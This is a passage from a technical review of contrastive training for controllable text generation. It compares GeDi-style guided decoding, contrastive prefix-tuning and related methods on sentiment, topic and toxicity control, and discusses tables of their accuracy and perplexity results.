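The model's log-likelihood gap between the two values should be T/α times the true gap. If T equals α, the model should match the data. If T is larger than α, L_d trains the model to exaggerate the difference, and if T is smaller, to understate it. The table assumes a true gap of 0.04 nats per token, as in the earlier saturation example, and sets α to 100. Its fourth column gives the posterior that the exponent produces for a model whose likelihoods are exactly right.

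| Tokens in the text | True gap (nats) | True posterior | Posterior with exponent α/T | Gap at which L_d is lowest (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 16 |
| 500 | 20 | 1.0000 | 0.98 | 100 |

A perfect model would thus be overconfident about short texts and underconfident about long ones, and L_d would move it away from the truth in both cases. If every training text had the same length, α could equal that length and the two losses would again share an optimum, but no single α suits texts of different lengths. The model cannot fully meet the separate targets either, because it generates text from left to right and cannot determine at the fiftieth token whether the text will end there or run to five hundred.

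The three-word language from the first section shows how exaggeration changes the generated text. In that language, real sports texts use "the" with probability 0.6, "goal" with 0.3 and "market" with 0.1, and business texts swap the last two probabilities. For one-word texts with α = ½, T/α is 2. The true ratio for "goal" between sports and business is 3 to 1, so L_d is lowest when the modelled ratio is 9 to 1. A sports model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.36 and 0.04 gives this ratio (again with the last two swapped for business), but it writes "market" less than half as often as real sports texts do. Its language-modelling loss is 0.93 nats per word, against 0.90 for a model that matches the data, so including L_LM moves the minimum of the weighted sum to somewhere between the two models.

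Whether this distortion is a fault depends on what the user wants. It is a problem for someone who needs a faithful sample of sports texts, but someone who wants a text that is unmistakably about sports may prefer it, and a classifier for attribute relevance would score such a text higher.

### Many topics as true/false questions

With two sentiments, Bayes' rule needs the likelihood of a text under two codes. With fourteen topics it would need fourteen, both in training and at every token of guided writing. Krause and colleagues avoided this by turning each topic into a yes-or-no question. The code for a topic consists of the word "true" and the topic's name, and the opposing code consists of "false" and the same name. A football report is a true example for sports and a false example for business. The model then compares two likelihoods however many topics there are:

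p(true | x, sports) = p(x | true, sports) / [ p(x | true, sports) + p(x | false, sports) ]

This version leaves out α/T and assumes that true and false examples are equally common.

After the recasting, much of the push to keep topics apart comes from the false examples. In an earlier example, a football report was 2 nats less likely under each of thirteen rival topics than under its own topic, sports, and the posterior of sports among all fourteen topics was 0.36. Under the code "false sports", an ideal model would predict an even mixture of the other thirteen topics, which makes the report 2 nats less likely than under "true sports". The posterior of "true sports" is then 0.88, and the push is only 0.12. But the same report also serves as a false example for business. The mixture for "false business" contains sports texts along with twelve other topics, so the report is only 0.4 nats more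 likely under it than under "true business". The posterior of "false business", the right answer, is then 0.60, and the push is 0.40.

Because the topic's name is an ordinary word, a user can also enter a name that never occurred in training. Krause and colleagues trained a model on four news topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), then asked for "climate" and got a news story about ocean acidity. They think this worked because the model started from GPT-2, which had already learned what such words mean. The recast code lets the model combine a new name with the familiar words "true" and "false".

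### Steering a larger model

To steer a larger model, the trained model (the guide) reads the text so far twice at each step, once after the wanted code and once after the opposing one. Each reading gives a probability for every possible next token, and Bayes' rule turns the two sets of probabilities into a posterior for every candidate, meaning the probability that the text has the wanted attribute if it continues with that token. Krause and colleagues multiply these posteriors into the larger model's own predictions:

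p_guided(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}, y) ∝ p_large(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) · p(y | x_1 … x_t)^ω

The exponent ω sets the strength of control, and a filter removes candidate tokens that fit the attribute poorly. The two models must divide text into the same tokens. In the experiments, a guide with 345 million parameters steered the largest version of GPT-2, GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion. This added about 60% to the computing time per sample. An earlier method, which used a classifier's gradients to change the model's activations during generation, added nearly 2,000%.

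Even when the guide is trained without a contrastive objective, the formula contrasts two conditions by dividing a token's likelihood under the wanted code by the sum of its likelihoods under both codes. If a token is equally likely under both, its posterior therefore does not depend on how common it is.

### When the trained model writes by itself

When the model writes text directly, it uses a single code and no larger model, so any contrast has to come from training. Krause and colleagues tested this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by their logical relation, such as whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. The model was given a sentence and a relation, and had to write another sentence that fit. Human judges found that it succeeded 75.3% of the time after plain conditional training, and 79.0% to 81.8% of the time with the contrastive term, depending on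 the term's weight.

This aspect is hard to learn by minimizing L_LM. The sentences "The man is asleep" and "The man is awake" share all but one word, so the label can account for only a small part of L_LM.

In a second experiment, on sentiment, the model trained on movie reviews and then continued passages from books with either the positive or the negative code. Human raters scored the positivity of each text on a five-point scale. After plain conditional training, texts written with the positive code scored 0.63 points higher than those written with the negative code. Training with λ = 0.6 nearly doubled this gap, to 1.21 points.

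Contrastive training raised perplexity, as expected for a model with limited capacity. Krause and colleagues show this in a plot without listing the values. Neither experiment shows how much of the gain came from modeling the attribute better and how much came from exaggerating it, which the exponent α/T encourages. IMDb movie reviews are often hundreds of tokens long, so unless α grew equally large, L_d rewarded more separation between the sentiments than real reviews have.

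When the model wrote text directly, it also drifted towards movie reviews, and the contrast could not fix this. In one example from Krause and colleagues' post, the prompt is a scene from a book in which a woman named Tracy greets two visitors in an office. The model continues with one more line in the same style, then turns to a film seen at the theater and ends by praising the cast and the script. In training, both sentiment codes had appeared only before movie reviews. Vocabulary about films is about equally likely under both codes, so it cancels in L_d and is not discouraged, while L_LM trains the model to produce it.

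### When the trained model guides GPT2-XL

The movie vocabulary cancels during guided writing too, which helps there. A word such as "cinematic" is about equally likely after both codes, so its posterior is close to ½ and whether it appears depends mainly on GPT2-XL's own predictions. With the same prompt about Tracy, the guided text stays in the office, where she opens a laptop and shows her visitors their route on a map. Raters found the guided texts as book-like as unguided GPT2-XL texts.

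Control was also stronger than in direct generation, but contrastive training did not strengthen it further. The table shows the four comparisons, and the "Without L_d" column gives results for models trained with L_LM alone.

| Who writes | Measure | Without L_d | With L_d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Sentences with the requested relation (MNLI) | 75.3% | 79.0–81.8% |
| The trained model | Gap in positivity, book passages | 0.63 | 1.21 |
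| GPT2-XL with a guide | Gap in positivity, book passages | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| GPT2-XL with a guide | Texts on the requested topic, four topics | 61% | 74% |

On sentiment, the guide without L_d produced the largest gap. In their post, Krause and colleagues write that discriminative training makes the models much better classifiers and helps them steer more effectively. Their topic results support the claim about steering, but their sentiment results do not. A better classifier isn't necessarily better at steering, because steering requires scoring each token as it is generated, whereas classification can use the complete text.

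The recasting may partly explain why topics benefited when sentiment did not. The sentiment model only has to use one word to identify the kind of text, whereas the topic model has to combine the topic's name with the word before it, because codes such as "true sports" and "false sports" share the name. A topic model that relied mainly on the name would have only a slightly higher L_LM, but its predictions after the two codes would be nearly the same, so it would guide generation poorly. L_d penalizes this directly. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also differ in their data and in the number of values.

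Krause and colleagues trained another guide to recognise toxic comments and used it to steer GPT2-XL away from them. They wrote 100 prompts that were likely to provoke abuse and asked people to rate the continuations. Average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, while linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 4, a difference of borderline statistical significance. These figures compare a guide trained with λ = 0.6 to no guide, so they show that steering works but don't measure how much L_d contributes to it.

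Krause and colleagues report in an appendix that the toxicity guide also tended to end sentences early, probably because a full stop is one of the safest tokens in the vocabulary, while almost any word could start something offensive. They fixed this by adding a bias of 2 in favor of the non-toxic value when computing the posterior, and by never filtering out tokens with a posterior above 0.97.

The bias works because it brings high posteriors closer together. Suppose an ordinary word has a posterior of 0.50 and the full stop has 0.75. With ω = 10, the guide weights the full stop more heavily by a factor of (0.75/0.50)^10, or about 58. Adding 2 to the log-odds of both raises the posteriors to 0.88 and 0.96, and the factor drops to 2.3. A clearly toxic word with a posterior of 0.01 only rises to 0.07, so the guide still suppresses it.

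### Why a contrast at sampling can replace one in training

The three-word language shows exactly how the two contrasts are related. Suppose a general model writes "the" with probability 0.6 and the other two words with probability 0.2 each. A guide that matches the real sports and business texts gives sports a posterior probability of 0.50 given "the", 0.75 given "goal" and 0.25 given "market". This example omits the exponent α/T and the filter to keep the arithmetic simple.

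| Writer | the | goal | market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sports texts | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| General model with guide, ω = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| General model with guide, ω = 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| General model with guide, ω = 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Sports model at the lowest L_d for T/α = 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

With ω = 1, the guided model matches real sports texts. With ω = 2, it writes "goal" nine times as often as "market", the same ratio that the exponent α/T implied for a directly trained model. A user who wants the attribute more strongly can therefore raise ω during generation, without needing a guide trained to exaggerate it. Classifier-free guidance in image generators uses a similar contrast between conditions during sampling.

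If training with L_d just stretched all the gaps between the codes by the same factor, it would do little that a larger ω could not. It can help a guide only by changing which tokens separate the values, for example by making the model respond to "true" and "false" where it had ignored them. The results on GPT2-XL are consistent with such a change, but the experiments don't test for it. Comparing guides at a single ω is also probably not very informative, since a guide with smaller gaps might catch up at a higher setting.

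Steering also removes the main danger of L_d. Model B from the first section had the right posteriors but generated "the" far too rarely, a flaw every user would notice if it wrote text directly. It still steers exactly as well as a model that matches the data, because the formula uses only its posteriors and leaves the choice of ordinary words to the larger model. High perplexity in the guide is therefore harmless in itself.

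The text in the row for ω = 10 consists almost entirely of one word, which shows the limit of the approach. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) named this failure "Attribute Collapse" in *Air-Decoding*. They found that fluency falls quickly once the strength of control passes a critical value. Their guides were GPT-2 prefixes trained with L_LM alone, so the contrast that proved too strong came entirely from applying Bayes' rule at sampling.

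Zhong and colleagues give an example in which the prompt is "The painting" and the wanted sentiment is positive. The word "good" has a probability of 0.1 under the positive prefix and 0.01 under the negative one, so its posterior is 0.91. The word "of" has probabilities of 0.03 and 0.05, so its posterior is 0.375. With ω = 10, the guide would favor "good" over "of" by a factor of about 7,000, although "The painting good" is ungrammatical. Zhong and colleagues therefore replace each probability p with −1/ln p before they apply Bayes' rule. The posteriors become 0.67 and 0.46, and the factor shrinks to about 40. "Good" still ranks above "of", but the ratio between its values under the two prefixes falls from ten to one to two to one, whereas contrastive training usually widens such ratios.

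Zhong and colleagues also reran GeDi for comparison, using the medium-sized GPT-2 to generate text in both methods. They measured accuracy with a separate classifier and perplexity with a larger GPT-2.

| Task | GeDi, accuracy | GeDi, perplexity | Air-Decoding, accuracy | Air-Decoding, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 94.23% | 169.86 | 96.82% | 26.66 |
| News topics | 94.27% | 104.46 | 97.21% | 31.18 |

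Besides using a different training loss, Air-Decoding damps the posteriors and uses prefixes where GeDi trains a whole model, so the table does not show that L_d made GeDi's texts less fluent. It does show that a guide can reach very high accuracy with no contrast in its training. Even so, *BetterV* (2024) uses GeDi's hybrid loss to steer a model that writes Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, towards designs with chosen properties.

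The guide can steer with only one pass per token, but then the contrast has to come from training again. In the three-word language, multiplying the general model's predictions by those of a plain sports model, without dividing by the rival's, would raise the probability of "the" from 0.60 to 0.82. Both models give "the" a high probability because it is common, so the product counts its frequency twice.

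*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of product, but its guide never trains on L_LM. The guide's loss is the contrast over texts from the first section, applied to a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, with both likelihoods raised to a fixed power. Training does not consistently raise or lower the probability of words that occur equally often in both answers, so the guide's probabilities can come to reflect what people prefer and not just what is common. In an answer about dealing with people who disagree, a guide trained on pairs of harmless and harmful answers gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel". At each step, the system multiplies the larger model's prediction by the guide's prediction raised to a chosen power, so it doesn't need to compute a prediction for an opposing condition.

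Xu and colleagues found that a guide with 7 billion parameters could steer a frozen model with 70 billion. *PARM* (2025) applies the method to several preferences at once. *UniARM* (2026) uses the same product with a single guide that takes the prompt and a weight for each preference as input, so a user can change the balance between preferences without retraining.

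## Contrastive prefixes: separating two, four and fourteen attribute values

GeDi needs a second model at every token. Qian and colleagues wanted a frozen GPT-2 to generate text with the chosen attribute without a second model, at close to its normal speed. They trained one prefix per attribute value, and GPT-2 uses only the prefix for the desired value when generating text. Because the other prefixes aren't used during generation, any contrast has to come from training, as it did when Krause and colleagues' model generated text directly.

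### What a prefix is

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, introduced prefixes as a lightweight alternative to retraining a whole model. They started from prompting, where putting the word "Barack" first makes "Obama" much more probable without changing any of the language model's parameters. A prefix affects the model in the same way, but it consists of trainable numbers that need not match any real word.

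Each transformer layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a content vector. To process a later token, the layer compares it with the earlier keys and takes a weighted mix of the matching content vectors. A prefix adds extra pairs of key and content vectors at every layer, as if more tokens came before the text. Qian and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so one prefix position takes 24 · 2 · 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. They gave each prefix ten positions, or about half a million numbers.

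The extra vectors are needed at every layer. When Li and Liang trained vectors only at the input, the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human text, dropped from 69.7 to at most 62.2 for describing restaurants from a table of facts. With 50 to 500 training examples, prefixes scored an average of 2.9 points higher than retraining the whole model.

Li and Liang trained every prefix separately, and they saw this as an advantage. A service could keep one prefix per user, train it only on that user's data, and add or delete it without changing the others.

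### What a prefix learns on its own

Training prefixes separately suits unrelated tasks better than it suits the values of one aspect. Suppose a positive-sentiment prefix and a negative-sentiment prefix are each trained on film reviews with L_LM alone. GPT-2 initially spreads its predictions over all kinds of web text, so the easiest way for either prefix to lower its loss is to make the language of film reviews, such as mentions of casts and plots, more likely. After that, distinguishing the two sentiments can lower the loss only slightly further, so the prefixes may remain much alike.

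Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, using a topic classifier that labels texts as world news, sports, business or science/technology. The classifier labels up to 98% of the film reviews in the IMDb dataset as science/technology, so that label serves as a marker of film-review content. When sentiment prefixes were trained with L_LM alone, 90.6% of the generated texts received this label, but only 71.9% had the requested sentiment.

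Meng, Michalski and colleagues saw the same problem during training in *Tuning Language Models as Training Data Generators for Augmentation-Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (2022). They gave each label of MNLI, the dataset of logically related sentence pairs, its own prefix and 16 examples. When they trained the prefixes on likelihood alone, a separate measure showed that the prefixes could get worse at distinguishing the labels. They suggest that phrases common to all the labels dominate the loss and lead the prefixes to produce similar distributions.

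### Training all the prefixes together

Qian and colleagues set w_1 to 0.8 and w_2 to 0.2 on every task. By the rearrangement in the first section,

0.8 L_LM + 0.2 L_d = L_d − 0.8 log p(x) + constant

Plain conditional training gives the two terms on the right equal weight. The new loss gives the posterior only 1.25 times the weight of the text's overall likelihood, but it also changes which texts each prefix learns from. Every review affects both prefixes when they are trained jointly, whereas a positive prefix trained separately never learns from negative reviews.

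At the start of training, the two prefixes are nearly the same and the posterior is about 0.5. Training on a positive review then raises its likelihood under the positive prefix with weight 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.90 and lowers it under the negative prefix with weight 0.10. When the posterior reaches 0.95, the weights are 0.81 and 0.01. With fourteen topics, the posterior starts at 1/14, so the upward weight is 0.99 and the downward weights on the other thirteen prefixes total 0.19.

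Qian and colleagues sum the log-likelihood over tokens without dividing by length. L_d may therefore have saturated on many of the long film reviews, which could have limited its benefit for sentiment.

Scoring every text under every prefix makes joint training slower and the prefixes less independent. If someone adds a fifteenth topic, the existing prefixes have not been trained against its texts. A prefix for one user's private data can be trained contrastively only if other users' data is available too. Generation is still fast, at 0.64 seconds per text compared with 0.51 for GPT-2 alone.

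### The effect of removing L_d

When w_2 is zero, the method is the same as prefix-tuning, so the comparison isolates the effect of the contrastive term. Qian and colleagues measured sentiment and topic with separately trained classifiers, toxicity with Google's Perspective tool, and perplexity with a larger GPT-2. AGNews contains news texts on four topics, and DBPedia contains encyclopedia entries in fourteen classes, such as companies, athletes and plants.

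| Task | Number of values | Score without L_d | Score with L_d | Perplexity without L_d | Perplexity with L_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 2 | 65.1% | 79.9% | 14.07 | 14.25 |
| Positive sentiment | 2 | 75.5% | 83.3% | 13.74 | 13.97 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 2 | 51.7% | 21.7% | 78.67 | 85.34 |
| AGNews topics | 4 | 85.5% | 91.6% | 24.31 | 22.69 |
| DBPedia topics | 14 | 56.5% | 90.3% | 25.17 | 35.41 |

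L_d improved control on every task. Perplexity barely changed on sentiment and fell slightly on AGNews, but it rose by 8% on toxicity and 41% on DBPedia.

When Qian and colleagues put the instruction "This is a negative review:" before the prompt and used no prefix, 71.6% of GPT-2's texts were negative. The negative prefix trained with L_d scored higher than this, but the one trained without L_d scored lower, even though it was trained on thousands of labeled reviews.

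All the prefixes came from a single random seed, so the table does not show how much results vary between training runs. Two other groups have repeated part of the comparison, training both kinds of prefix as baselines. Zhong and colleagues did so for Air-Decoding, with 5,000 texts per value, and Ma and colleagues did so for their own method. The table gives relevance without L_d, then with it, and the first row averages the two sentiments.

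| Experiment | Sentiment | Gain | AGNews topics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 70.3% → 81.6% | 11.3 | 85.5% → 91.6% | 6.1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 62.2% → 75.7% | 13.5 | 72.7% → 88.5% | 15.7 |
| Ma and colleagues | 71.9% → 78.7% | 6.8 | 84.8% → 85.8% | 1.0 |

Contrastive prefixes do better each time, but the size of the gain varies, especially on topics. For toxicity, Zhong and colleagues trained only the plain prefixes, which scored 49.2%, close to the original 51.7%. They copied the figure for contrastive prefixes from Qian and colleagues, so their results don't independently confirm the largest improvement on an attribute with only two values.

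Absolute scores from this period should also be treated with caution. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran twelve systems on the same prompts and scored them with the same classifiers. Most did worse than originally reported. GeDi's sentiment score was 91% when averaged over three classifiers but 97% by majority vote among the same three. Contrastive prefixes were not among the twelve systems. A comparison with and without L_d is less affected by this problem because the same classifier scores both sets of texts.

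### What L_d leaves in place

L_d makes the sentiment prefixes differ more but, as in GeDi, does not remove the film vocabulary they share. Consistent with this, Ma and colleagues found that adding L_d raised the share of texts with the right sentiment from 71.9% to 78.7%, while the share with the film-review marker fell only from 90.6% to 89.9%.

Ma and colleagues removed part of the common content during generation. They trained one more prefix, the general prefix, on all the reviews regardless of sentiment. At each step, GPT-2 computes a score for every token under the wanted prefix and under the general one, and the system combines them:

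score = α · score_wanted − (α − 1) · score_general

With α above 1, a word that scores high because it is common in film reviews loses most of that advantage, while a word that only the wanted prefix favors keeps it. This contrast at sampling increased the time per text from 1.3 to 2.5 seconds. Without L_d, it raised sentiment relevance to 80.3% and lowered the film-review marker to 84.8%. Adding L_d brought sentiment relevance to about 89%, so the contrasts in training and at sampling each contributed something the other did not. On AGNews, all four combinations scored similarly, between 84.8% and 86.7%.

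### Does detoxification depend on knowing what to avoid?

Qian and colleagues attribute the large drop in toxicity to the nature of the task. They argue that a topic prefix can succeed by adding suitable words, but a non-toxic text has to avoid certain words in certain contexts, which prefix-tuning cannot teach.

A non-toxic prefix trained alone learns only from acceptable comments, so nothing directly lowers the probability of abuse. Prefix-tuning by itself reduced toxicity only from GPT-2's 57.4% to 51.7%. With L_d, training on a toxic comment also lowers that comment's likelihood under the non-toxic prefix.

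However, the same is true of sentiment, where a positive prefix trained alone is never trained on negative reviews, yet L_d helped less. The prompts may explain the difference. The sentiment test used short neutral openings such as "The book". The toxicity test used 203 non-toxic openings from a collection of prompts that tend to provoke abuse. Polite comments seldom begin like this, so L_LM trains the non-toxic prefix on few such openings, while the toxic comments that L_d adds may contain many similar ones.

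Varying the prompts could help separate the two explanations. If the prompts matter, L_d should help sentiment much more when the model has to continue a complaint with positive text, and help detoxification less when the prompts are harmless. If avoidance itself matters, changing the prompts should make little difference. Qian and colleagues did not vary the prompts in this way.

### Does L_d matter more when there are more values?

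Qian and colleagues suggest that because DBPedia has fourteen topics, L_d pushes each prefix to capture the features unique to its topic. The gradient is consistent with this, since more competing prefixes at the same distance produce a larger push.

DBPedia gained more than AGNews even after allowing for its lower starting point. AGNews started at 85.5% and had less room to improve than DBPedia, which started at 56.5%, so it is fairer to compare odds. The odds that a text had the right topic rose from 5.9 to 10.9 on AGNews, a factor of 1.8, and from 1.3 to 9.3 on DBPedia, a factor of 7.2. The factors for negative and positive sentiment were 2.1 and 1.6, so the gain did not increase steadily from two values to four to fourteen, and was much larger only on DBPedia.

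DBPedia also differs from AGNews in that its entries share a rigid form, usually opening by stating what the subject is. A prefix trained alone could lower its loss a great deal just by learning that form. According to *Latent Diffusion for Language Generation* (2022), business and science/technology are the two most similar topics in AGNews, while some DBPedia classes, such as plants and companies, have very little in common. Qian and colleagues also trained for eight passes over AGNews but two over DBPedia. In those two passes, a plain prefix learns only from texts on its own topic, whereas a contrastive prefix also learns from texts on the other thirteen.

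The repeated experiments on AGNews show how much such details can matter. The gain from L_d ranged from 1.0 to 15.7 points, even though the number of topics was always four. That 14.7-point spread is about half the difference between the gains Qian and colleagues reported on AGNews and DBPedia.

A cleaner test would use only DBPedia and train contrastive prefixes for random subsets of two, four, seven and fourteen topics, with the same number of texts per topic. The plain prefixes would need training only once, because each is trained independently of the others. If the fourteen-way classifier scored every text, the plain result for a given topic would also stay the same across subsets, so any change in the gain from contrastive training would have to come from the other topics in the subset. Comparing subsets of similar topics, such as albums, films and books, with subsets of unrelated ones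 would separate the effect of the number of topics from the effect of their similarity. Training on the small subsets with a larger w_2 would show whether adding topics has any effect that increasing w_2 could not produce.

No published experiment appears to vary the number of attribute values both with and without L_d. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, with four datasets of texts labelled for several aspects, giving between 8 and 40 combinations. Contrastive prefixes had an average accuracy of 79.8%, compared with 76.2% for a model with control codes like CTRL's, but their perplexity was higher, at 82 compared with 52. The two methods differ in much more than L_d, and the benchmark does not vary the number of values within a dataset.

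The strongest hint comes from another experiment, in which Qian and colleagues trained prefixes for two sentiments and fourteen topics in the same run. Removing L_d lowered topic relevance far more than sentiment relevance. The discussion of two-aspect control below covers this experiment.

### Learning from a few labeled texts

Qian and colleagues also trained contrastive prefixes on 1,000 labeled texts per value and on only 24.

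| Labeled texts per value | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Toxicity | AGNews topics | DBPedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 66.9% | 81.3% | 18.8% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.3% | 31.1% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| All | 79.9% | 83.3% | 21.7% | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| All, without L_d | 65.1% | 75.5% | 51.7% | 85.5% | 56.5% |

On DBPedia, training with the contrastive objective on 24 texts per topic gave much better control than training without it on the full dataset. However, training on so few texts made the output less fluent. On AGNews, perplexity was 56.3 with 24 texts per topic and 24.3 with 1,000, close to the 22.7 with the full dataset.

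Training on more data did not steadily reduce toxicity. Of the three sets of prefixes, the one trained on 24 texts produced the least toxic output, with a perplexity of 95, and the one trained on 1,000 texts produced the most toxic, with a perplexity of 69. Less toxic text was also less predictable here, but predictability cannot fully explain the differences in toxicity. The plain prefixes had a perplexity of 79, and their output was still far more toxic than that of the set trained on 1,000 texts.

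There are no results for plain prefixes on the small datasets, so the table doesn't show how much of this efficiency comes from L_d. Li and Liang found that prefixes in general also do well with little data. Meng and colleagues tested a discriminative loss more directly, using prefixes on a CTRL model with 16 examples per label on seven language-understanding tasks. Adding the loss, which compares the labels token by token, changed the share of generated texts that fit their label by between −1.3 and +0.8 points and raised perplexity on all seven tasks. Their loss is not quite L_d, but the result gives no reason to expect a large benefit from L_d at this scale.

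Meng and colleagues then used the contrast less directly. They kept a likelihood loss but weighted each token separately. A small network learned the weights so that a training step on the weighted loss would also separate the labels. Words such as "good" and "bad" should then count for more than "the movie". The discriminative loss influenced the prefixes only through these weights and never directly lowered a text's likelihood. The weighting raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.1 points and lowered perplexity on all seven tasks.

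### GeDi and human judges

Qian and colleagues also compared their prefixes with GeDi. According to the classifiers, GeDi controlled sentiment and topic better and wrote less fluently.

| Task | GeDi, score | GeDi, perplexity | Contrastive prefixes, score | Contrastive prefixes, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 96.7% | 151 | 79.9% | 14 |
| Positive sentiment | 96.0% | 106 | 83.3% | 14 |
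| Toxicity (lower is better) | 20.5% | 166 | 21.7% | 85 |
| AGNews topics | 96.4% | 119 | 91.6% | 23 |

The short prompts may have put GeDi at a disadvantage. Krause and colleagues had tested its sentiment control with prompts of at least 150 characters, but the prompts in this experiment averaged only 12, which Qian and colleagues suggest as one reason for GeDi's poor language. The experiment also used GPT2-medium for both methods, while Krause and colleagues had steered the larger GPT2-XL.

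Qian and colleagues then asked people recruited online to compare continuations of the same prompt. The judges chose the continuation that best fit the attribute and, separately, the one with the best language. Three people judged each of 100 prompts per task, and the majority decided. PPLM is the much slower gradient-based method mentioned in the section on GeDi.

| Method | Sentiment, best fit | Sentiment, best language | AGNews, best fit | AGNews, best language |
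|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with an instruction | 29% | 38% | 17% | 29% |
| PPLM | 16% | 24% | – | – |
| GeDi | 21% | 16% | 49% | 17% |
| Contrastive prefixes | 34% | 22% | 34% | 54% |

On sentiment, people chose GeDi's texts less often than the classifier scores would suggest. Qian and colleagues think that when several texts fit the sentiment equally well, judges pick the better written one, despite being told to ignore language quality. On topics, GeDi came first for fit and the contrastive prefixes came first for language quality. The instructed GPT-2 had a lower perplexity than the prefixes (15.4 against 22.7) because its texts were repetitive, and repetition is easy for a language model to predict.

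The judges often disagreed. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement, was 0.39 for sentiment and 0.30 for topics. With only 100 prompts, the lead of 34% over 29% for sentiment fit could easily be due to chance, while the lead of 54% over 29% for language on topics is less likely to be.

These judgments don't show the effect of L_d, because the judges never saw texts from prefixes trained without it. Zhong and colleagues had judges rate both kinds of text on a five-point scale. Relevance was higher with the contrastive prefixes, by 0.49 points on sentiment (2.28 to 2.77) and 0.46 on topics (2.85 to 3.31). Fluency rose by 0.11 on sentiment and fell by 0.11 on topics. The judges therefore noticed the stronger control, but average relevance stayed near the middle of the scale even with L_d.

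### A contrast without labels

Computing L_d requires a label that identifies the correct prefix for each text. Qian and colleagues also tried to train two prefixes on texts with no labels. An encoder, built from another copy of GPT-2, reads a text and selects the prefix that best matches it. The frozen GPT-2 then predicts the text using that prefix, and L_LM trains both the prefix and the encoder. A second loss term keeps the encoder from always selecting the same prefix. Half of the input tokens are hidden during training so that the prefix carries more of the information.

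The contrastive term is a margin loss on the posterior. With ŷ for the prefix that the encoder picks and ȳ for the opposite one,

L_c = max(0, m − |p(ŷ|x) − p(ȳ|x)|)²

Both posteriors come from GPT-2's likelihoods by Bayes' rule, and m is a fixed margin. If m is 0.6, posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4 differ by 0.2 and give a loss of 0.16. Posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2 give zero loss, and so do 0.2 and 0.8, where the text fits the opposite prefix better. L_c therefore only requires the posteriors to differ by at least m. L_LM has to determine which one is higher, by making the text more likely under the prefix that the encoder picked.

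On comments, training without labels reduced toxicity to 17.6%, lower than with labels, but perplexity rose to 100. Without L_c, toxicity was 60.1%, slightly higher than for GPT-2 with no prefix.

On film reviews, the prefix for positive sentiment produced positive texts 77.6% of the time. The prefix for negative sentiment failed, producing negative texts only 40.7% of the time, less often than GPT-2 without a prefix (43.8%).

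| Training | Positive texts, positive prefix | Positive texts, negative prefix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, without L_d | 75.5% | 34.9% | 40.6 |
| With labels and L_d | 83.3% | 20.1% | 63.2 |
| No labels, without L_c | 64.1% | 45.1% | 19.0 |
| No labels, with L_c | 77.6% | 59.3% | 18.3 |

L_d widened the difference between the two prefixes by more than 20 points. L_c left that difference almost unchanged and made the texts from both prefixes more positive, so its apparent success on positive sentiment did not come from better control.

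Qian and colleagues' plausible explanation is that the training doesn't require the encoder to sort reviews by sentiment. It can sort them by any difference that helps GPT-2 predict the text, such as the type of film or the reviewer's style, and L_c then strengthens that distinction. Abusive and ordinary comments differ so much in wording that the encoder is likely to separate them by itself. Even then, someone has to read some output to find out which prefix produces toxic text.

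### Controlling sentiment and topic together

A user may want a negative text about a film or a positive one about a company. One could train prefixes for such combinations directly with L_d, but few datasets have labels for both sentiment and topic. Qian and colleagues had Amazon reviews labeled for sentiment and DBPedia entries labeled for topic, and tried two ways of combining them.

The simpler way to control both sentiment and topic is to train the sentiment and topic prefixes separately, each set with its own L_d, and place one of each before the text. The order of the two prefixes made no difference. The other way is to train all the prefixes together. Each text has a label for only one aspect, so an encoder like the one in the unlabeled method predicts the value of the other aspect. An extra loss on the known labels trains the encoder. The last column gives perplexity for negative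 texts, then for positive texts.

| Method | Negative texts, sentiment | Negative texts, topic | Positive texts, sentiment | Positive texts, topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with an instruction | 75.1% | 44.1% | 66.7% | 43.6% | 18, 18 |
| Separate training | 66.0% | 64.9% | 81.8% | 71.2% | 18, 17 |
| Joint training | 81.2% | 76.9% | 88.9% | 73.1% | 41, 38 |
| Joint training without L_d | 61.0% | 38.1% | 81.0% | 45.3% | 34, 28 |
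| Joint training without the encoder's loss | 78.2% | 86.1% | 90.7% | 86.5% | 78, 61 |

Joint training gave better control than separate training but more than doubled perplexity. Without L_d, joint training gave worse control than separate training on every measure. For negative texts, removing L_d cut topic relevance from 76.9% to 38.1% and sentiment relevance by 20 points. For positive texts, it cut topic relevance by 28 points and sentiment relevance by 8.

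The aspect with fourteen values lost far more than the aspect with two, even though the prefixes for both were trained in the same run with the same weights. This is better evidence than the comparison of AGNews and DBPedia that the number of values explains the difference, but it is not conclusive, because the topic labels again came from DBPedia and the sentiment labels from a different source.

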